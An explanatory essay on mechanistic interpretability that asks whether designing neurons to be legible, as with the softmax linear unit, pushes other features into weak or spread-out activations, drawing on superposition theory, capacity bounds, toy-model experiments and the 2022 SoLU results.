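# Does making some features of a neural network legible by design hide others?

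## The concern and the terms it uses

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules from a network's internal activity and connections. Most people in the field study networks as they are. Others change the architecture or the training beforehand so that people can understand more of the finished network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this interpretability by design.

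In an early attempt to make a language model legible by design, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced one small mathematical step in the model with another, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). People could then make sense of more of the model's parts. But in their paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, they warned that the change might be making some of the model's contents legible while making others even harder to see.

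### A small language model from the inside

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running sum of the starting vector and these additions the residual stream.

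Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. With h for the token's vector in the residual stream, an MLP layer computes

a = σ(W₁h + b₁), then output = W₂a + b₂.

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The activation function σ acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each number in the list a is the activation of one neuron, and there are usually far more neurons than numbers in the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron as a pattern detector paired with a fixed vector. The better the input matches the pattern, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

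Pythia 70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, contains a neuron that detects German text. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) recorded each neuron's activations on English and German text from the European Parliament, 10,000 values per language, and tested how well a threshold on each one could distinguish the two languages. Neuron 669 in layer 3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms; a perfect detector scores 1.) They then held that neuron at its average value for English text. Fixing a part of a network at a set value or switching it off is called ablation. This ablation raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on German text by more than 10%. Part of the increase was a direct effect of losing the neuron's output, which raises the probability of common German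 tokens. The rest came through later parts of the network that complete common German phrases only when the neuron is active.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in German. A neuron can track German without the network relying on it. In Pythia 70M, 229 neurons each reached an F1 of at least 0.85 as German detectors at some point during training, but ablating most of them one at a time made no noticeable difference to the loss. Neuron 669 both detects German and is used by the network. It is also legible, because a person can correctly say what it responds to and what it does.

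The term "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. Counting every function of the input as a feature lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand excludes, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found but chemists have not. They leaned towards the third definition, that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The second definition is unsuitable for the question of hidden features because it rules out unreadable features by definition, which would dismiss the worry about SoLU without anyone having checked a network.

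The last component is LayerNorm, an operation that transformers apply at several points. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. The vectors (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) both become (−1, 1) before any rescaling, because LayerNorm removes their overall size and keeps only the relative pattern. So if a vector consists entirely of small numbers, LayerNorm can scale it up before the next computation. When a LayerNorm follows, it can therefore be a mistake to dismiss a neuron's weak activations (those that are small beside its own largest outputs) as noise, which is easy to do when skimming the neuron's record.

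### Why a feature might line up with a neuron

Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. The stronger the feature, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A feature's direction may run along the axis of a single neuron, which makes the feature neuron-aligned, or diagonally across the axes of hundreds of neurons.

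The activation function gives features a possible reason to be neuron-aligned. Where a vector passes only through linear operations such as matrix multiplication, its axes are arbitrary. One can rotate the vector, build the reverse rotation into the next weights, and get the same output from different coordinates. With an activation function such as ReLU, rotating first can change the result. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the result depends on which axes the function acts along, those axes are special, and they are called a privileged basis.

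Experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) support this reasoning. They used activation functions whose special directions could be rotated away from the usual neuron axes. This separated the function's effect from anything else that might favour those axes, and the paper identified the activation function as a direct cause of the observed alignment.

A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks that solve the same task. They prove that if a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers, then each neuron whose nonlinearity the task uses must match a single neuron in the other network, up to rescaling. For ReLU, this is because the kink at zero in a neuron's response shows up in the next layer, and no linear map can smooth it away. If every neuron in the layer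 is necessary for the task, every neuron has a counterpart. The theorem is only about agreement between networks, which could match perfectly on neurons that no human can interpret.

The residual stream has no activation function acting on its coordinates, so by the same argument its axes should mean little. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They paired each axis in one model with its best-correlated axis in another, then did the same after a random rotation. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than the native axes. Residual-stream axes are therefore slightly special, for reasons that are still unclear (the training algorithm is one possible cause). MLP neurons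 are special by construction, which is why the designs that aim for legible neurons work on MLP layers.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Training need not align a single feature with a special axis. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to tell from this neuron's activity alone which of the four is present. Neuron 669 in Pythia 70M, by contrast, is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour for both.

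Quirke and colleagues take polysemantic neurons to be the typical kind in transformers. A short list of neurons can still explain much of what a model computes, even if some of them have several roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts.

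The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each feature then also produces a weak signal for several others, but this interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. Superposition is a hypothesis about why people observe polysemanticity in neurons, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains unproven for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

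The activation function pushes features towards single neurons, but the network can store more features by spreading them across neurons. Designs like SoLU strengthen the push towards single neurons.

### The concern

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU makes some features line up with neurons, where they are easy to read, but leaves others in weak activations, where they are still essential to the network's computation and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary network. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons could miss the other features entirely, which would, in their words, "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

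That warning contains two claims. The first is that the redesign made certain features of the network harder to read. The second is that the person reading the network mistakes a partial account for a full one. Either claim could be true without the other, and different evidence is relevant to each.

### What can happen to a feature

The German neuron in Pythia 70M is easy to read, but Quirke and colleagues note that the phrase features that depend on it are not aligned with single neurons. One of these features, "the last two tokens begin a common German phrase", can serve as a test case. Suppose someone retrains the model with a design meant to produce legible neurons.

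The feature might become readable, with one neuron that responds only to that opening. It might disappear, in which case the model completes the phrase less well. It might move to a less readable form, spread over more neurons or held in activations so weak that a reader skips them, while the model completes the phrase as well as before. Or it might stay in the same sort of group of neurons and go unnoticed because the researcher has a long list of newly labelled neurons and stops looking. An overlooked feature is no less readable than before and can be addressed with better bookkeeping, but a feature that has moved to a less readable form is a real drawback of the design.

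Telling these apart requires measurements on both the original and the redesigned network. One is the loss on text where the feature matters. Another uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from all the activations in a layer. An intervention that removes what the probe found can then show whether the network uses it.

| Outcome for the feature | Loss on the relevant text | Where the probe finds it | Effect of removing it |
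|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes readable | No worse | In one neuron, at weak as well as strong activations | Ablating that neuron raises the loss |
| Dropped | Worse | Nowhere | Nothing to remove |
| Moves to a less readable form | About the same | Across more neurons, or in weaker activations, than in the original | Loss rises, though no single neuron accounts for it |
| Stays and is overlooked | About the same | Spread much as in the original | Loss rises about as much as in the original |

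Each measurement can mislead. An average over all text may barely change when the network can no longer handle a rare phrase, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in the SoLU paper that overall loss can hide weaknesses in particular areas. A probe can find information that the network never uses, as the 229 German detectors show. It can also miss a feature stored in a form too complicated for a simple classifier, so failing to find a feature does not establish that it is gone. Ablation can understate the importance of whatever was removed because, as Barez and colleagues point out, models often have redundant pathways that can serve as backups.

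The two hardest cases to tell apart are a feature that moved and one that stayed, since both leave performance intact and go unlabelled. Only a comparison with the original network can distinguish them, and it is noisy because two training runs never put everything in the same place. When de Varda and colleagues compared two Pythia models that differed only in random seed, the best-matched axes of their residual streams correlated at only 0.30 on average. To show convincingly that a design displaced a feature, researchers would need several training runs of each version to check that the shift exceeds what chance produces.

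An easier check, which does not require knowing in advance which feature to look for, is to keep the neurons that people have labelled, fix everything else in the layer at its average, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Bricken and colleagues use a version of this check as one of their criteria for a good decomposition, which is that the features should account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the loss. Some shortfall is normal. Barez and colleagues say that a known circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together perform a task, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A large shortfall in a redesigned network would show that its unlabelled parts still do important work, but it would show that the redesign hid something only if the same test on an ordinary network left less unexplained.

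## Theory: limited capacity and the incentive to mix features

Two theoretical arguments suggest that designing neurons to be legible will displace some features. First, a layer has a fixed number of neurons, so a feature that takes a whole neuron leaves less room for the others. Second, training minimises the model's prediction error, which can be lower when a neuron responds to several features than when it responds to one. The mathematics of both arguments is sound, but whether either applies to a real transformer depends on how many features compete for its neurons and which loss it is trained to minimise.

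### Dividing a limited space

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data so that they would know the features in advance. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is often zero and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then reconstructs the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on features the experimenters designated as important.

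With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were almost always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

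Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere with one another, and the ReLU removes only part of that interference. If only one feature is present, any feature that points partly the opposite way gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. The serious errors come when overlapping features occur together, which happens less often when features are rare.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured the room that each feature gets by what they call its capacity:

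Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero for directions at right angles and grows in magnitude as they overlap. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and each overlap lowers it. A feature that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity, in different notation, and called it "dimensionality".

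In a space of D dimensions, the capacities add up to at most D. To prove this, let G be the table of all the dot products, with gᵢ as its ith column, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto the space that these columns span, which has at most D dimensions. Since gᵢ lies in that space, its ith entry, Wᵢ·Wᵢ, equals the dot product of gᵢ with the ith column of P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² is at most |gᵢ|² times the squared length of that column. Since |gᵢ|² is the denominator of Cᵢ, Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the ith column of P. The squared lengths of all the columns add up to the number of dimensions P projects onto, so the capacities add up to at most D.

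If three features in two dimensions have directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −1/2. Each feature then has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the total is 2, the most that two dimensions allow. If feature 1 instead has its own axis, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other axis, feature 1 has a capacity of 1 and the others have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, so the total is still 2.

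The two layouts fail on different inputs. With the constant b at zero, both perfectly reconstruct any feature that occurs alone. In the star, if two features are present at full strough, both come back at half strength. In the second layout, feature 1 always comes back intact, but features 2 and 3 cancel out when they occur together, and the network loses both. The squared errors over the three possible pairs sum to 1.5 for the star and 2 for the second layout, so the star is better if the features matter equally, although the second layout has an axis that a person can read.

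This is a small example of the concern about SoLU, because making one feature clean makes two others less clean. A third dimension removes the conflict, because each feature can then have its own axis and a capacity of 1. In an MLP layer, adding a dimension means adding a neuron.

### Which features lose out, and how

The bound limits total capacity but does not determine how a network divides it, or whether a feature that gets less becomes harder to read or disappears. Scherlis and colleagues treated the division as an allocation problem, assuming that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. At the best division, no small transfer of capacity between features can lower the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if the benefit of extra capacity would exceed this shared level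 even there, and gets no capacity if the benefit would be below that level even at zero.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one small case exactly. The target is a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. A network with too few neurons approximates it by squaring the input to each neuron and adding up the results. Suppose there are three features and two neurons, each feature is present a fifth of the time with a strength spread evenly around zero, and two of the features have an importance of 1. The third feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it gets, is then 3V/(2 + V) − 1/3, where V is its importance. At V = 1, all three features get 2/3 of a dimension. When V reaches 1.6, the third feature gets a full dimension and the others get 1/2 each. When V falls to 0.25, the third feature gets nothing and the others get a full dimension each.

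These limits depend on how rare the features are. If each is present only 5% of the time, the network drops the third only when its importance is below about 0.06. If each is present more than 60% of the time, sharing is never worthwhile, so the network keeps the two most important features and drops the other. A network that is short of space can therefore either make features share it or discard some of them, and it tends to make rare features share.

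Elhage and colleagues found the same outcomes when they trained networks to store two features in one dimension, varying the second feature's importance and how rare both features were. Each network left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or used the whole dimension for it. The shifts between these outcomes were sharp, so in this setup a slight change in the training data could change what happened to a feature.

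The bound limits a layer with 512 neurons and 2,000 features to an average capacity of at most 0.26 per feature. If a redesign gives 400 features a neuron each, the other 1,600 share the remaining 112 dimensions, or about 0.07 each. Dropping those 1,600 features should make the model's predictions worse, as the original form of SoLU did. Squeezing them into less space may hardly affect the loss if they seldom occur together. A feature can still work with a small capacity because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

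The example also assumes that the layer was already full. Capacity depends only on the angles and lengths of the directions, so it stays the same if all of them rotate together. A layer can give every feature a capacity of 1 and still have only polysemantic neurons if the features' directions run diagonally to the neuron axes. Scherlis and colleagues mention this cause of polysemanticity but leave it out of their analysis. Where it is the main cause, a design that turns the features towards the neuron axes makes them readable without taking capacity from other features.

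### When a shared neuron lowers the loss

The argument from the loss function applies even to a layer without superposition. Bricken and colleagues arrived at it after trying for some time to build language models with only monosemantic neurons. They had expected such models to predict text much worse than ordinary ones, but thought they would still be valuable for research.

Language models minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In Bricken and colleagues' example, the input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or does not.

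Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it fires, the model predicts the right token with certainty, and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model gives three tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So the polysemantic neuron has the lower average loss, although a single neuron has no room for overlapping directions.

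The reason is that an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a neuron that fires only for A is on just a quarter of the time. If A made up more than two fifths of the inputs, a neuron for A alone would give the lower loss. Few features of text are anywhere near that common.

Bricken and colleagues saw the same effect in training runs. They tried several ways of making fewer neurons active at once, going as far as one-hot activations, where only one neuron in the layer can be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They concluded that a model that minimises cross-entropy will generally represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer features monosemantically. They judged the architectural approach to be "more fundamentally non-viable" and turned to sparse autoencoders. But they were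 aiming for a language model with no polysemantic neurons, and their failure to produce one does not rule out a design that makes half the neurons legible.

They also noted an exception. A network that minimises squared error may do equally well with either kind of neuron, and may even do better with monosemantic ones if some features matter more than others. The four-feature example shows both possibilities if squared error replaces cross-entropy as the score for the predicted probabilities:

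| Inputs | Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| All features equally common | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A in 30% of inputs, the rest equally common | A only | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| A in 30% of inputs, the rest equally common | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When the features are equally common, squared error depends only on the number of feature groups the neuron can distinguish, not their sizes. Cross-entropy is lower when the groups are more even, so it rewards mixing. This difference matters for interpreting the toy experiments, many of which use squared error for convenience.

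The result changes if there are two neurons and at most one can fire at a time. The layer then has three states: neuron 1 fires, neuron 2 fires, or both are silent. With four features, at least two must share a state, so the lowest possible loss is (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35. If neuron 1 fires for A and neuron 2 for B, with silence for C and D, both neurons are monosemantic. If neuron 2 instead fires for both C and D, with silence for B, only neuron 1 is monosemantic. The loss is 0.35 in both cases, so it does not favor the legible arrangement.

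A list of what the two neurons in the legible arrangement respond to would omit C and D, even though the model predicts those tokens when both neurons are inactive.

The tie arises only because there are nearly enough neurons. With 100 equally common features and nine neurons, of which at most one again fires at a time, the best scheme assigns ten features to each of the ten states, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the nine neurons were monosemantic, the other 91 features would share the state in which no neuron fires, and the loss would be 0.91 × ln 91 ≈ 4.10. With no neurons at all, the loss would be 4.61. So when features far outnumber neurons, requiring the neurons to be monosemantic removes most of their benefit.

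All these examples use on-off neurons, but real neurons have graded outputs, so a feature can hide in a weak activation. A single neuron could be inactive for A and fire weakly for B, more strongly for C and most strongly for D. If the model computes its score for each token as a suitable linear function of that one activation, it can distinguish the four levels and bring the loss close to zero. Anyone who looked only at the neuron's largest activations would label it a detector for D.

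### What extra neurons change

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) reported more encouraging results for legible designs in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They randomly compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained a network with one layer of ReLU neurons to recover the originals. About eight features were present at a time, and the loss was squared error. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the neuron's total response when they presented the features one by one.

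With 1,024 neurons, networks that differed only in learning rate (the size of the steps in training) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most legible of these networks, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four each had a nearly monosemantic neuron. So the task had both legible and illegible solutions with the same loss, and the course of training determined which one a network reached.

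The monosemantic neurons shared a negative bias, where the bias is the constant added to a neuron's input. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its feature is fairly strong, which filters out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every network with biases around −1 and let them drift towards zero as training began. This reliably produced legible networks at comparable loss. On a second task, in which the network had to output absolute values, the more legible networks had lower losses, though this also required a slower drift or a higher learning rate.

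Chance can also produce mixed neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that a network's random starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when there is enough capacity for every feature. A design could undo this mixing without hiding any features.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and found that larger layers had more monosemantic ones. Starting from negative biases had an effect on the loss too small to see below 256 neurons, made the loss slightly worse between 256 and 512, and made it slightly better above 512. At 512 the layer has one neuron per feature, which is where the capacity argument would suggest the change should come. They tentatively interpreted polysemanticity as a way for a network to make up for having too few neurons. Extra neurons take more computation, however, and when they tried to reduce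 it by removing connections at random, even modest cuts made the loss much worse.

Even the most legible networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, which responded to most of the features. The group had about as many neurons as the compressed input had values (33 neurons for 32 values, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). In one network, Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together added a small amount to the output for every feature, roughly 9–16% of its strength in the input. A weak signal for a feature is usually interference but occasionally real, so the best estimate of the feature's strength is slightly above zero, and these neurons raised the output to match.

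That resembles the worry about SoLU, since most of the network is legible and the rest does useful work that a list of readable neurons would omit. But the remaining neurons hid no features, because every feature also had a readable neuron. Networks without the negative biases also had far more polysemantic neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues could not explain what those did. In this experiment, making most of the network legible made the rest easier to understand, which is the opposite of the effect feared with SoLU.

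It is unclear how much this result applies to language models. The networks minimised squared error, which avoided the incentive to mix features that made Bricken and colleagues' attempt fail. The result also depended on few features being present at once. When the expected number reached about twice the size of the compressed input, almost no neurons were monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

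The experiment also shows how missing features can go unnoticed in the overall loss. In networks where some features were much rarer than others, monosemantic neurons kept appearing long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these networks were still learning the rarest features, which contribute almost nothing to the loss.

### Whether MLP layers are crowded

The capacity argument applies only where a layer holds more features than it has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that this is true of MLP layers, even in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. She does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where she sees a much greater need for compression. In Pythia 70M, for instance, six MLP layers with a total of 12,288 neurons write to a residual stream with 512 dimensions.

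She objects to superposition in the neurons as well mainly because it would create too much interference, and she thinks correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The earlier *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) calculates how such errors build up. It packs T small networks, each d neurons wide, into one large network with D neurons per layer, and assumes that any input uses at most z of the small ones. The number of values the large network can store grows exponentially with D, but the limit is far lower if it has to compute with them over several layers, because activity from the small networks in use leaks into idle ones and returns as noise in the next layer. To keep this noise smaller than the signal, T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

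This noise first appears in the second layer of computation. Toy networks with a single layer of neurons, such as those of Jermyn and colleagues, don't have it, so results from them may understate the drawbacks of superposition in a deep transformer.

Even so, the formula leaves room for computing in superposition. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer has space for 250 separate networks four neurons wide. If no input uses more than five of them, the formula allows about 2,500. The factors it leaves out could cancel much of that tenfold gain. Still, Linsefors and Bushnaq gave an explicit construction for computing in superposition, so interference does not make it impossible. Linsefors's claim is better read as a judgement that it will not be worthwhile in trained transformers.

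Two other findings support her view. A toy network once appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would be a clear case of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, but that count is informative only if VPD finds nearly all the active parts.

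Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the opposite assumption, that neurons are polysemantic. But they agree with Linsefors that the residual stream is crowded, which limits what any design for legible neurons can achieve. Even perfectly legible units would have to communicate through the stream, so two units that never work together could appear to have a strong connection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in ordinary models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

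A harder problem for Linsefors's view, which she raises herself, is that language models appear to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write facts directly into an MLP layer's weights, without training, storing as many facts per parameter as information theory allows. A layer has many more parameters than neurons, so the facts can greatly outnumber the neurons. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether each fact is itself a feature or only an association between features, such as a name and a sport. Either way, a design that gave each fact its own neuron would have to leave out most of the facts.

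If Linsefors is right about MLP neurons, the capacity argument is much weaker for designs like SoLU. The argument from cross-entropy still applies, because a neuron can merge features without superposition. In the one-neuron example, the neuron fires identically for A and B, and the network holds no information anywhere about which of them is present, so no better method of reading the network could recover the distinction.

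## The softmax linear unit experiment of 2022

When Elhage and colleagues published their work on SoLU in June 2022, they had not yet written their paper on toy models of superposition. They could explain small transformers that had only attention, but despite a lot of effort they had made very little progress on MLP layers. They suspected that superposition was the reason. They could either train models that have less of it or untangle the features of a finished model, and they tried the first because they guessed it would be easier.

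The researchers also wanted the new models to perform as well as ordinary ones. They pointed out that anyone can make a network interpretable by replacing it with a linear regression, but the regression would perform very badly. They doubted that companies spending millions of dollars on a model would pay millions more for the same performance in a more readable form.

### How SoLU favours single neurons

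Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so each neuron passes on a fraction of its input, and that fraction depends on nothing but the input itself. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, then

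SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), or for neuron i: xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Each neuron's output now also depends on the other neurons. With the input (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron gets a 95% share, and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). With (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron gets a quarter, and the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). With (4, 1, 4, 1), the two neurons with large values each get nearly half, and the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The function therefore leaves a large value on one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a value spread over many neurons.

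The effect is much stronger in a layer of realistic width. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one neuron in such a layer has an input of 10 and the rest have zero, its output is about 8.8. If instead 100 neurons have an input of 1 each and the rest have zero, the input vector has the same length, but each of the 100 neurons outputs about 0.0008. The second output vector is about a thousand times shorter than the first, so someone looking at those 100 neurons would see almost nothing.

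SoLU also makes it harder for two features to share a neuron. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* that when the features occur together, the neuron responds by more than the sum of its responses to each alone. Ignoring the shared denominator, an input of 1 gives 1 · e ≈ 2.7, but an input of 2 gives 2 · e² ≈ 14.8. The next layer can't simply treat the combined response as the sum of the two features.

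### The cost, and the LayerNorm that removed it

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues thought this was to be expected under the superposition hypothesis, because if a layer works partly by letting features share neurons, discouraging the sharing should make the model worse.

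The researchers then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, so that the layer computes LN(SoLU(x)) before multiplying by its output weights. This removed the performance penalty. They trained pairs of models with between one and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size. In most cases the loss differed by about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms), on a total loss of 1.6 to 3. At 50 billion parameters, using SoLU improved performance as much as making an ordinary model 1% larger.

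They also ran seven standard tests to look for weaknesses in particular areas. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent pattern overall. The lower TriviaQA score might be a sign that the design squeezes out rare facts, but one difference in each direction among seven tests is weak evidence of that.

Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement was due to LayerNorm undoing some of what SoLU does.

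To see why, write Z for the softmax's denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). It is a single positive number shared by the whole layer, so

SoLU(x) = (1/Z) · (x * exp(x)).

Because LayerNorm removes a vector's overall size, the factor 1/Z makes no difference to its result. Multiplying every entry of a vector v by a positive number α also multiplies the mean μ and the standard deviation σ by α, so LayerNorm returns (αv − αμ)/(ασ) = (v − μ)/σ, as it did before. Therefore

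LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x)).

The softmax's denominator has no effect on anything the model computes after the LayerNorm. A model trained with the activation function x * exp(x) and the same LayerNorm would be the same model. Elhage and colleagues mention that one could train that version and switch to SoLU afterwards. The denominator changes only the values between SoLU and LayerNorm, which are the values they chose to interpret.

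A layer with four neurons shows the effect in numbers. LayerNorm's learned rescaling is left out.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Length | Feature on two neurons | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2.8 |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) | 1.2 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2.0 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.0 |

SoLU makes the single-neuron vector three times as long as the other, and LayerNorm then makes their lengths equal again. Someone who reads the activations between these two steps sees one strong feature and one weak one, although the later layers receive both at the same strength.

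LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which turns a vector such as (1, 1, 1, 1) into zero, so it can restore a feature only if the feature makes some neurons higher than others. In practice, LayerNorm also adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how much it can enlarge a vector that is almost zero.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when strong and weak features occur together. Suppose a feature raises the inputs of neurons 2 and 4 to 1. On its own, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) leaves LayerNorm as (−1, 1, −1, 1), with a gap of 2 between the neurons that carry the feature and those that don't. If neuron 1 also has an input of 4, the output is about (1.73, −0.57, −0.60, −0.57), and the gap is only 0.03. The strong neuron raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, which almost eliminates the weaker pattern.

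Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models develop two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever one of them is present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm scales them up only then. The calculation proves that a layer with SoLU and LayerNorm can work like this, but only experiments can show whether training produces such layers.

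### What people could read in the neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons more legible, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU and ordinary models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all. For each neuron, a rater saw text passages, typically 20, containing the tokens that activated it most, with the tokens shaded red according to the strength of the activation. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a theme and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The three raters had co-written the paper but did not know which model each neuron came from.

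In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons were marked as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

Sampling 60 neurons per model gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A gap of 25 points is nearly three times that, and it appeared at four model sizes, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9-point gap at 64 layers is about one standard error, which is compatible with no benefit. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the largest model's neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would not recognise within two minutes. They also thought that something about deep models might weaken SoLU's effect. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and legibility matters most in large models.

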